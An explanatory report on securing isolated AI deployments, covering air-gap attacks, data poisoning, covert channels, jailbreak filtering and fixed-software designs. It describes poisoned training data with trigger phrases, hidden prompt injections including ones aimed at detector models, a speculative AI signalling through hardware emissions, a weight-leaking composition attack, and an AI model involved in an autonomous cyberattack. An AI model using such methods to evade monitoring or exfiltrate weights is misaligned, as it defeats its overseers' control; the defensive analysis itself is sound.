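A hash from the same web page as the file is weak evidence that the file is genuine, because an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. A signature is stronger evidence, since forging it requires the publisher's private key. But it only shows whose key signed the file, and the publisher may have unknowingly signed something harmful. RAND cites a common Linux utility whose maintainer unknowingly included a backdoor that was discovered in 2024. Attackers have also signed hundreds of malicious programs with keys stolen from Microsoft.

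Software dependencies are another weak point. In December 2022 an attacker replaced a package that was installed automatically with test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. The replacement copied sensitive data from machines that installed it. It could not have sent that data out from an isolated machine, but it could still have damaged files or altered results. Opening a model file can also be risky. RAND mentions a flaw found in 2023 that let attackers run their own code through Transformers, a popular library for loading models.

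### Transfer takes hours and review can take weeks

Moving a 1 TB model across the gap takes only a few hours. A data diode that carries 1 gigabit a second can send the model's 8 trillion bits in about 2.2 hours. The receiver can't report missing data back through the diode, so the sender usually includes extra data for repairing small losses. If the hash still doesn't match, somebody has to request the file again by another route, and sending it twice takes 4.4 hours. With a drive that reads and writes 200 MB a second, copying the model on and off takes about 2.8 hours, plus the time to carry the drive across.

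Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft says how long it should take to review an incoming model or dataset. The closest figure is in RAND's SL4 rule for changes to the code that gives access to the weights, which requires at least 24 hours between proposal and approval so that several people have a chance to notice a malicious change. If the same minimum applied to an incoming model, it would be nearly 11 times as long as the transfer through the diode.

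Reviewing a large text dataset could take far longer. One person reading at 100 bits a second, RAND's upper estimate for reading speed, would need about 2,500 years to read 1 TB. If automated screening flagged 0.01 percent of it, reviewers would have 100 MB to read, which would take about 2,200 hours, or nearly six weeks for ten people working eight hours a day.

Thiergart and colleagues allow for this by letting the organisation review either everything the detectors flag or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. Flagged data that nobody reviews would presumably stay outside, since the draft forbids moving in data that has failed screening. A small software package from a known publisher takes much less work to review, and a sensible operator would not make it wait in the same queue as a training set. The wait matters most when the package fixes a security flaw.

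### Can screening catch malicious data?

Scanners miss some malware, even though malware has to do something harmful when it runs. Poisoned training data and malicious prompts can be harder to detect because they may look like ordinary text. Poisoned data may change a model's behaviour only after training, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears in a request, and a malicious prompt may be plain English hidden in a document. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and consider even the best current defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

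They nevertheless require screening for all data that a model might take in, including images, audio, code and configuration files. The argument is that many attackers are unsophisticated. Screening stops known attacks, and the samples it catches can help improve the detectors. RAND similarly recommends a separate component that identifies and blocks adversarial inputs, but it regards such AI-specific measures as less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

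False alarms strengthen the sceptical case. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1,000 of the billion documents in a training set. A detector that catches 90 percent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 900 true alarms and about 10 million false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 11,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found, and the detector would miss the other 100 poisoned documents. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the reviewers' work but let more poisoned documents through. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also try different wordings until one passed. If the detector is a language model, a poisoned document may also contain instructions aimed at it.

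Thiergart and colleagues cite rather old evidence for their pessimism, two surveys from 2018. They welcome both better detectors and network designs that would reduce the need for them. Isolation already provides some of that protection against malicious prompts, because a model that obeys one has no outside connection through which to send secrets, though the model can still sabotage work inside the isolated network. Poisoned training data is harder to contain, since the altered behaviour becomes part of the weights and goes wherever the laboratory later deploys the model. A laboratory facing a state attacker is probably safer bringing in less data, from fewer sources, and expecting screening to catch only the cruder attempts.

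### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and became public in 2010. It used at least four software flaws that the vendors did not yet know about. According to press accounts that RAND cites, the attackers set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and broke into five suppliers beforehand. Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything back, so a perfect barrier against outgoing data would not have stopped it. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected US Defense Department networks from a USB device that someone found in a car park at a base in the Middle East.

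The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all were for espionage, although at least one could also be used for sabotage. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a newly inserted drive. About half could only carry data out, while the rest could also bring in commands.

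ESET attributed all 17 tools to well-resourced groups of the kind that usually work for states. Air gaps have worked fairly well in that ordinary criminals, who break into connected systems every day, seem not to attack isolated ones. But 17 is surely an undercount, because security companies find much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send over the internet, and isolated machines send none. Several of the tools had been in use for years before anyone exposed them.

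All 17 attacked Windows. Most AI servers run Linux, but that is only weak evidence that they are safer, because the attackers presumably wrote code for the systems their targets used. Windows computers may well also handle the drives before they reach the servers.

Later cases follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government body in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, the attack needed several trips:

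1. Someone plugged an infected USB drive into an isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder. The malware installed itself and saved a description of the computer on the drive.
2. When the drive went back into an internet-connected computer, malware there sent the description to the attackers, who replied with programs to run.
3. The drive returned to the isolated computer, where the malware ran the new programs without anyone clicking on anything.

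Staff could have broken this chain after the first trip by using drives only to carry data in, then destroying them or keeping them inside. The malware could then neither send out data nor receive instructions based on what it found. Write-once discs serve the same purpose. The one-way rule does not stop the first infection, and it works only if people follow it.

Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan's army received eight counterfeit USB sticks during earthquake relief work in March 2024. Six carried malware that infected a computer as soon as someone inserted the stick. The army required staff to scan external drives on receipt and during use, yet the virus stayed in the closed network until February 2025, when a soldier complained about a slow computer. By then, staff had connected the infected sticks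 to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

A later scan identified the virus, so the earlier scans were probably missing or out of date. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian-language account, *Вирус из Китая проник в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель*, that the army broke its own security rules. This fits an ESET researcher's warning that an air gap does not protect against outdated systems or poor employee habits. Using a staging area with its own scanning station and disabling USB ports everywhere else would make security depend less on each soldier remembering to scan.

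Attackers are still developing such tools. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026) analysed a set that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributed to a North Korean group. One program hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so opening a familiar document also starts the malware. Another uses a hidden folder on the drive to pass commands in and stolen files out. Park does not identify any isolated network that the tools breached.

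### Leakage by radio, sound and power

Computers give off radio waves, sound and heat, and their power use changes with the work they do. With a side channel, an attacker measures these signals while the machine runs normally and works out part of what it is processing. With a covert channel, malware already on the machine deliberately varies the signals to send a message. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, October 2026) reports on a new covert channel that works only on a computer the attacker has already infected.

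Such channels are usually slow. The table assumes a steady 1,000 bits a second.

| What leaks | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | About 250 years |
| The same weights compressed sixteenfold | 62 GB | About 16 years |
| A private add-on to an open model | 100 MB | About 9 days |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second |

RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak the full weights this way. A decryption key is a much better target, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup or a drive in transit between two enclaves, needs only the key to read it. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room by measuring electrical signals.

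How much to spend on this problem depends on the attacker. In its 2021 survey, ESET found no confirmed real-world use of a covert radio or sound channel and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. Cases since then support that priority for most organisations. Thiergart and colleagues, who are planning for attacks by the most capable states, also require shielding against radio emissions. They add that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions.

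Keys need separate protection whether or not the room is shielded. The SL5 draft requires each accelerator in an enclave to keep its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read. It also calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations with the keys that protect the weights, for instance by splitting a secret between them. The operator should never send a key on the same drive as the file it decrypts. If a key leaks, replacing it protects only files encrypted afterwards, because a thief who has a copy of an older file can still decrypt it with the old key.

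## What users and operators lose without a connection

A disconnected model can still hold a conversation, because it needs only its weights, some accelerators and the user's prompt. Users and operators mostly lose the services around the model, which usually run on other organizations' computers. The operator can replace some of these services with local copies, but others stop working.

### Which functions survive

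| Function | Without a connection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, summaries, help with code | Works | The model and the prompt are on site |
| Translation, speech and text recognition | Works | Each is another model that can run on site |
| Search over the organisation's documents | Works | The documents and their index are on site |
| Installing packages and models | Needs a local registry | The usual sources are public websites |
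| Logging in | Needs a local identity service | The cloud provider's login servers are out of reach |
| Logs, alerts and encryption keys | Need local systems | Hosted services cannot receive the data or return the keys |
| Licence checks | Need an offline licence | The program cannot contact its vendor |
| Web search | Stops | The pages are outside |
| Outside tools, such as a supplier's database | Stops | The model's request cannot reach them |
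| Extra capacity at busy times | Stops | Requests cannot go to rented machines |

Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software in a customer's own building, has an air-gapped version that keeps much of this working. Google lists translation between 105 languages, text recognition in 46 and speech recognition in 13. These services need their own accelerator machine, so the customer has to buy more hardware.

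Document search doesn't need the internet. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. An embedding model converts every passage in advance, then converts each question when a user asks it. The system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* lists two embedding models for isolated sites, each accepting up to 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. Staff have to split longer documents and rebuild the index as documents change, which they can also do offline.

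Local replacements for online services work, but the operator has to maintain them. Google's package includes a software registry, an identity service, logging, key storage and a scanner for known software flaws. Someone has to import new scanner data regularly, or the scanner will miss recent flaws. Customers must also supply licences for all third-party programs in Google's isolated marketplace. A program that normally checks its subscription over the internet would need a licence file or a local licence server instead.

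Without a connection, the controls for the cloud also have to move to the customer's site. Microsoft (2026) describes a disconnected version of its product in which a virtual machine on the site replaces the cloud control plane.

Software that runs locally may still need an occasional connection. Foundry Local, Microsoft's tool for running models on one's own computer, needs internet access to download models and components for the first time, according to the *Foundry Local CLI reference*. The connected version of Google Distributed Cloud can run without a network for up to seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Run AI anywhere with Google Distributed Cloud innovations*. A buyer who wants permanent isolation should test a product offline for more than a week.

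Users will probably miss web search most. A model has no built-in information about events after its training data ends, which can be well before its release. Microsoft gives September 2024 as the end of the training data for GPT-5.1, a version dated November 2025, so without web search the model would have been more than 13 months out of date at release. The operator can import manuals, laws or news archives for local search, but each batch must go through the staging area.

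An isolated service has no overflow capacity for busy times. Suppose a server handles four requests at once, each takes 20 seconds, and 12 people send one at the same moment. The last four wait 40 seconds before the model starts on their requests. A connected service could send the extra eight to other machines. An isolated one needs enough accelerators of its own for its busiest hour, and if that hour is three times as busy as the average, two thirds of the capacity is idle on average. *On-prem LLM deployments*, a handbook from Modular, which sells software for running models, says that buying and installing more GPUs can take weeks or months.

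### Synacktiv's first version

*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes how the French security company Synacktiv built an isolated LLM service for its staff. The company handles confidential client data and research that it did not want to send to a cloud provider. Its teams wanted help translating and proofreading documents, reading logs and analysing code.

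Staff reach the server from their own computers through an authenticated gateway, so the design, which Senges calls fully air-gapped, is closer to a private network with no internet access. The program that runs the model has no network connection of its own. It exchanges data with a web server on the same machine through a special file, and the web server passes on only a few approved types of request.

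After trying several models, the team chose gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from OpenAI. At 4 bits each, its weights take up about 60 GB and fit on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory, which cost about €9,000. The rest of the card's memory holds key-value caches for four users, after the team cut the maximum prompt from 131,072 tokens to 126,000. Each project gets its own card, and the server has room for four cards. This keeps the projects' data separate, but a busy project cannot use another's idle card.

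The first version left out document retrieval, agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software), connectors to other systems, custom training and any storage of users' data. Senges explains that a smaller project would be ready sooner, and that each of these features would raise security questions the team preferred to put off.

A search index has to respect each document's access rights, or the model may quote a confidential contract to someone who should not see it. An agent needs permission to change things on other systems, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document could do more damage. A connector gives an intruder on one system a path to another. But none of these features needs the internet. Synacktiv left them out as a precaution and expects to add several later, so disconnection is not really why its users went without them.

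Without retrieval, users have to paste in whatever the model should read, which is why Synacktiv's team wanted a model that accepts long prompts. In its tests, the server took about 24 seconds to process a 131,072-token prompt before it began to answer. That delay is tolerable for reviewing a large body of code but annoying for a quick question about it.

An isolated site can also lose speed by not updating its software. In the tests, Senges built the newest version of llama.cpp, the program that runs the model, and it ran nearly twice as fast as in published results from about six months earlier on the same hardware. A site that had imported the older version and never updated it would have been getting about half the speed from the same €9,000 card.

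Isolation didn't solve every privacy problem. An earlier version of llama.cpp had a status page that revealed the text of users' prompts to anyone who could reach it. Cutting the internet connection would not have stopped a colleague from reading them. Synacktiv turned the page off and blocked its address at the web server.

### Agents on a defence network

*AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a talk at the Devoxx Belgium developer conference, shows that tools can work without a connection. Gheorghe-Roman, a software architect at the defence software company Systematic, described moving an AI service from a demonstration to daily use on an air-gapped defence network.

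A model uses a tool by writing a structured request, such as a database query, which another program carries out before returning the result. This works on an isolated network if the tool is also on that network. The team had no hosted tools, so an agent that normally relies on an online map or code repository would need a local substitute.

Gheorghe-Roman also points to hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. A connected team that finds its model unreliable can often switch to another company's by changing an address and a key. An isolated team has to import and test a replacement, which may not run well on the accelerators it already owns. It also can't give the model web search to check facts, so people have to do more of the checking. Gheorghe-Roman lists human oversight among the things the team had to build into the isolated system.

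### Which models can run disconnected

Most isolated sites run downloadable models such as Synacktiv's because the vendors of closed models keep their weights secret. A vendor that put its weights in a customer's isolated building would have no connection through which to detect a theft.

That has begun to change. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the first closed frontier model available for customers' own data centres, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its latest models that way. In August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available in an air-gapped configuration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The air-gapped product runs only on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026),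 which presumably makes the weights easier for Google to protect than they would be on a machine the customer had built.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's closed models for US government customers in two isolated clouds, one for secret and one for top secret work. Microsoft's GPT-5.2 announcement (2026) describes both as air-gapped. An agency using one of them shares a large isolated service instead of running its own server, which avoids much of the capacity problem. Other organisations can request access to a preview of a third option, described in Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*. It runs models from Microsoft's catalogue or the customer's own registry on the customer's hardware and can work without the internet.

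The isolated versions have fewer features. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, a model on the air-gapped product can consider at most 32,000 tokens at once, including the prompt. That is enough for about 15 passages of the maximum size that Google's embedding models accept. Online, Google offers a version of its newer Gemini 4 Neon with a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, about 33 times as many. A user with a 300-page report could give the online model the whole text but would have to give the isolated model extracts.

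Agents have also come late. When Microsoft put GPT-5.2 on its classified clouds in January 2026, it listed better support for agents, monitoring tools and safety guardrails as work still to do. Three months later, Google announced a design that uses other companies' software to run agents entirely inside the customer's boundary. Even a connected local product can start out incomplete. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) lists missing performance data and no support for user identity among the preview's known problems.

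The office software around the model may be older as well. Microsoft offers disconnected customers Exchange Server, SharePoint Server and Skype for Business Server, which its cloud customers left for Teams years ago.

### How long new versions take to arrive

The table compares three models' public release dates with the dates they arrived on isolated clouds. It also includes GPT-5.6 on two connected US government services, to show how much delay occurs without an air gap.

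| Model | Public release | Government or isolated service | Arrival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Azure Top Secret, isolated | January 2025 | About 8 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as a preview | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | 27 August 2025 | 155 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret, isolated | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT for government, connected | 4 August 2026 | 26 days |
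| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government, connected | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |

The first arrival date comes from FedScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. The Gemini row is based on the assumption that Google's August release included Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Google had promised. The starting date for GPT-5.6 is the day Microsoft made the model generally available on its commercial cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported the first of the model's two government launches, and Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced the second.

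Over the three isolated releases, the gap shrank from about eight months to five weeks. But three releases from two companies are a small sample, and the GPT-5.2 release may have been unusually fast, because Microsoft says it sped up the release to meet demand from government customers. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide updated on 9 August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent addition to the classified clouds. GPT-5.6 had been on Microsoft's commercial cloud for only 31 days by then, so its absence does not show that the gap had grown again. Sanfilippo also cautions that the arrival of services on Microsoft's government cloud isn't entirely "predictable or assured".

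Users' models are also older, on average, than the gap on arrival suggests. GPT-5.2 was five weeks old when it reached the classified clouds, but nearly eight months old by the date of Sanfilippo's update. If a vendor delivers a new model to an isolated site every six months, always five weeks after its public release, users will have a model between five weeks and about seven months old. More frequent deliveries would help them more than cutting the delay by another week.

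Testing and approval probably cause most of the delay. Copying even a 1 TB model across an air gap takes only hours, and connected government services face delays too. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a planned launch on the US military's platform for unclassified work. The service went live on 31 August, about eight weeks late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch.

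Operators can move a downloadable model onto a disconnected server as soon as they have checked it, without waiting for a vendor or a government programme. But they still have to decide that an upgrade is worth the effort. When Senges published the account of Synacktiv's server in March 2026, the model it ran, gpt-oss-120b, was at least seven months old. The team had picked it because it offered the best balance of speed and quality on their hardware, so a newer release would not necessarily have served them better.

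### Losing the vendor's monitoring and filter updates

A hosted model's vendor can look for misuse across all its customers and change the filters for everyone at once. Anthropic described such a system for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when its main concern was people using the model to make biological weapons. The filters can block a prompt or an answer immediately, and slower systems then examine stored conversations, within limits set by privacy and retention rules. The slower systems cannot stop an answer that has already been sent, but they have more time and computing power, so they can catch misuse the filters missed. They also show how often the filters block harmless requests.

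Anthropic uses what it finds to deal with jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and has companies watch public forums and black markets for new ones. Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to generate many similar examples, and it trains a filter on them so that the filter also blocks variations. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat is.

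On an isolated site, the first filters can still run, though they use some of a fixed supply of accelerators, but most of the rest of the process stops working. The vendor doesn't see jailbreaks tried there, so it cannot learn from them. Jailbreaks discovered elsewhere keep working until the site imports a new filter. Suppose the vendor needs seven days to retrain the filter, the site takes deliveries every 30 days, and checking each delivery takes two days. If the new filter just misses a delivery, the site gets it after 39 days, while online customers get it after seven.

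The filter also blocks some harmless requests. The vendor would normally notice a pattern in its data and adjust the filter, but isolated users have to collect examples and get permission to send them out. On a classified network, the examples may be secret.

The vendor also loses the ability to withdraw or restrict a model quickly. Kelley notes that GPT-5.6 reached government users weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. After such an incident, a vendor can add limits to its hosted model the same day, but it can only ask an isolated customer to add them.

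How much this matters depends on who can use the site. A public service has to expect jailbreak attempts from millions of strangers, while an isolated one may have a few hundred employees whom the organisation has vetted and can identify. Outsiders can try a jailbreak only by hiding it in a document that enters the network. The operator can keep complete logs on site and question an employee whose prompts look suspicious, whereas a vendor usually can't question the holder of an anonymous account. Anthropic's filters are aimed particularly at people with only basic scientific training who want help making a weapon, and few such people are likely to be working on a well-vetted isolated network.

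That argument is fairly strong for casual misuse and weaker for a dishonest insider. It fails for an organisation that itself wants to misuse the model, since that organisation controls the logs and may be able to switch off the filters. A downloadable model may not have a vendor filter at all.

Anthropic lets approved organisations with legitimate scientific work bypass some of its filters after vetting, but it continues to monitor them and can turn the filters back on. An isolated site could apply the same vetting and do its own monitoring, but the vendor would have to trust the results.

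Vendors may therefore offer their most sensitive models only online. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive cybersecurity work. Google offers it only to approved customers, through online connections and under terms that cover abuse monitoring. A security team on an isolated network would have to do without it or send its work to a connected system.

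## Running only approved, fixed software

An operator who has to keep a server connected can still stop people from running unapproved software on it. An intruder may get in through a flaw in the web gateway, but can't run a program to copy the weights unless somebody has approved it. This requires a series of checks that begins when programmers choose their software packages and continues while the server answers requests.

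### From source code to a running server

Suppose a company wants to serve a model with an open-source inference engine that depends on 200 other packages. A full chain would have seven steps:

1. Programmers pin the packages, which means listing the exact version and hash of each one. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match.
2. Two machines build the software separately from the same source code. If the build is reproducible, the results are identical to the last bit, so any difference is a reason to investigate.
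3. The release team signs the finished image with a private key.
4. When a server starts, code built into its hardware checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this verified boot.
5. While the server is running, the operating system blocks every program that is not on the allowlist.
6. The hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, which is the attestation. Another computer compares this record with the approved release and withholds the key to the weights if the two differ.
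7. The security team regularly compares the server's files with a read-only reference copy. RAND calls this copy a gold image and expects such checks from SL3 upwards.

| Check | What it stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned packages | Substituted packages and unnoticed changes | The pinned version was sound |
| Reproducible build | Malicious code added by one build machine | The source code and compiler are sound |
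| Signature | Changes made after the build | Nobody has stolen the key or deceived the signers |
| Verified boot | Malware that loads at startup | The hardware and its built-in key are sound |
| Allowlist | New programs on a running server | Intruders cannot take over an approved program |
| Attestation | A server secretly running other software | The chip protects its key, and somebody checks the record |
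| Gold image | Altered files that other checks missed | The copy is clean, and a trusted machine does the comparison |

An intruder who takes over an approved program while it is running can get past all seven, because the files on disk stay the same and an attestation made at startup still matches. Restarting the server often helps, because it clears malware that exists only in memory, and verified boot stops the malware from installing itself permanently. But the intruder can use the same flaw again until somebody fixes it.

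Allowlisting is harder on an AI server than on a cash machine, which does the same few things for years. Much AI software is written in Python, and if the list covers only Python itself, an intruder can run any Python script. The NIST catalogue behind the SL5 draft therefore suggests that a list can cover individual scripts, modules and drivers. Inference engines may also compile small programs while they run, to suit a particular model and chip. To keep the software fixed, the operator has to compile them in advance and repeat the work for each new model or type of chip.

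### Pinning packages and waiting before an upgrade

Pinning would have stopped some installations of the malicious PyTorch package in December 2022. If a team had already listed the genuine package's hash, its installer would have rejected the replacement with an error message. But the affected users were installing test versions of PyTorch, which people do to get the newest code, so many of them probably had no such list. A team that made its first list while the malicious package was available would have pinned that package.

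A waiting period helps with that problem. A company that installs new releases only after they have been public for 14 days will never install a malicious release that somebody discovers after three days, but the wait doesn't help if the discovery takes 60 days. Likewise, a team that stayed on a version of the Linux utility that predated the backdoor was safe only until it upgraded.

The wait also delays every security fix by 14 days. The company can exempt urgent fixes, but then an attacker has a reason to describe a malicious release as urgent, so somebody has to read the changes in an urgent release before approving it. The wait's effectiveness depends partly on less cautious users installing the release first and noticing that something is wrong.

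### The SL5 draft's rules for enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues would block all software in a weight enclave by default. Before a program is signed, it has to pass testing strict enough to guard against attacks by states. Their draft lets each organisation decide how often to review its list of approved programs.

The ban on interactive coding in enclaves rules out notebooks, in which a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and decides what to try next. If testing and signing a program takes four hours, a researcher who used to try 20 ideas a day in a notebook gets only two rounds in an eight-hour day. The researcher can put many variations into one program, or ask the security team to approve a program with adjustable settings. But if the settings allow too much, people could use the program to run unapproved code.

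The outer SL5 Network allows code that has not passed the full human review, so researchers can develop a method there on a less sensitive model and send only the finished program into the enclave.

The rules for enclaves also cover the accelerators. Each accelerator is connected to an ordinary computer, its host, which normally tells it what to calculate. An intruder who controls the host could give the accelerator malicious code. The draft requires the accelerator itself to check the signature on all code, down to individual operations such as multiplying two matrices. It must also prove its identity to other accelerators before they exchange data, without relying on the hosts.

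An accelerator in an enclave accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and it checks the signature with keys built in at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues require this because the firmware carries out all the other protections. An attacker who replaced it could turn off memory isolation, encryption and attestation. A laboratory that discovers a flaw in the firmware would have to wait for the manufacturer to sign a fix.

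Commercial accelerators don't yet meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the host's processor, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control both. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to negotiate with them while a chip is still being designed.

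### Leaking data with approved operations

Signing every operation does not stop an intruder from using approved operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

A simple example uses matrix multiplication, which every language model needs. The accelerator multiplies numbers derived from a prompt by a matrix of weights and passes the result to the next operation. Suppose an intruder on the host replaces the prompt's numbers with an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix leaves it unchanged, so the result is a copy of the weights. The intruder then calls another approved operation, which normally returns the finished answer to the host. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, these two steps would release 67 million weights.

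The draft gives two possible remedies. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations as well as their signatures. The result of an early multiplication would have to go to the next layer of the model, not straight to the host. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that works this way and doesn't require trust in the host's processor.

The other remedy is to fuse many operations into one larger program, called a kernel, that returns only its final result. The host can't interrupt a fused kernel halfway and collect the intermediate values. Someone must still verify that no kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with others. A laboratory could adopt this remedy without the manufacturer's help, but Thiergart and colleagues expect it to make the software more complicated.

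Both remedies would probably make the serving stack less flexible. An inference engine changes its operations to suit prompt length, the number of users and the state of the cache, and the security team would have to approve every permitted variation. A new model architecture would need new sequences or kernels. Until accelerators have such protection, the egress cap at the enclave's boundary is an important second defence, because an attacker who copied the weights would still have to get them out.

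### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute is a public service that runs fixed software while connected to the internet. Apple's phones and computers send it requests too difficult for the models on the device, such as summarising an email. Apple introduced it in 2024 and explained the design in a technical post, *Private Cloud Compute*.

The post describes how administrators endanger privacy on ordinary AI services. They can usually open a remote shell, which lets them type commands on a server from elsewhere. In an emergency, it is hard to limit what they do with it. Someone backing up a failing server could copy users' data by accident. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to use the same access.

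Apple built servers without a remote shell, a debugger or a general-purpose logging system. Apple signs a list of permitted code for each server, and nobody can change the list while the server is running. The server also can't compile new code. Its security chip creates new encryption keys for stored data each time the chip restarts, which makes previously stored data unreadable.

Users' devices check which software Apple's servers are running. Apple records a measurement of every release in a public log from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed. Before sending a request, the device gets the server's attestation and compares it with the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. An Apple employee who wanted to run spying software would have to get it signed and listed, which would leave permanent public evidence.

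Outsiders may have to wait to examine that evidence, because Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if an update becomes available. A bad release could handle requests for up to three months before independent researchers saw it. After that, they can run the release on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the published source code includes the program that filters the logs leaving a server.

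Attestation identifies the software on a server but doesn't show that the software behaves as documented. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) report that the service's servers accepted a credential from a Mac after the team overwrote its signature with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature. Tokens intended for a single use worked two to five times. The team still needed a valid token to make a request, so the missing check did not open the service to everyone.

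Apple publishes only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the published source produced the software on the servers, and have to analyse the finished programs instead, which is much slower. Confirming that match is the second link of the chain, and the later links are harder to check without it.

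In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the same five requirements as in 2024, including public verification and no privileged access for administrators. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. For components that could leak users' data, attestation now depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker should not be able to fake it by compromising one vendor's keys. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple launched the new version without all the protections in place and planned to add the rest gradually over the summer.

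### Finding faults without a debugger

Apple's engineers have a harder time diagnosing faults. If a service started giving garbled answers to one rare kind of request, engineers at an ordinary company would look up the failed requests, open a remote shell on an affected server and add more logging until they found the cause. Apple's engineers see only measurements and log messages that were defined and reviewed beforehand. To record one more number, they may have to build, review, sign and list a new release, and they still can't read the failed request. They can try to reproduce the fault on a test machine, but they may not know which prompts to try.

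Apple evidently still allows some debugging. Its security guide has a chapter on managing, observing and debugging the servers while protecting privacy, according to a contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company documents.

An update to the serving stack can make a model's answers worse, and even staged testing like Alibaba's does not catch every fault beforehand, so operators need a way to diagnose faults quickly. Users may notice that the model has suddenly become worse without seeing any error message. Leaving the software unchanged avoids new faults of this kind but also preserves existing ones.

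The quickest way to fix a faulty new image is often to go back to the previous one, which the team has already tested and signed. But an intruder may also want servers to run the previous image, because it may contain a flaw that the new one fixes. An operator could allow the older image for two weeks after each release and then withdraw its approval. If the operator first installed a new image on only 10 of 1,000 servers, a fault that ruined every answer on those servers would affect only about 1 percent of requests.

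Engineers can do much of the diagnostic work without running a debugger on the servers that handle customer data. The operator can keep a few test servers with a debugger and no customer data, and regularly send a fixed set of test prompts to the real servers. If the answers change after an update, the engineers know when the fault began without reading anyone's conversations. They will still miss faults that the test prompts don't trigger, so there is good reason to let users choose to send in bad answers.

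### Weights built into silicon

The most extreme form of fixed software is a chip with the model built into its circuits. An intruder can't replace the weights with altered ones. The chip also saves time and energy because each weight is already where the calculation takes place, while an ordinary accelerator has to fetch weights from memory repeatedly as it generates tokens.

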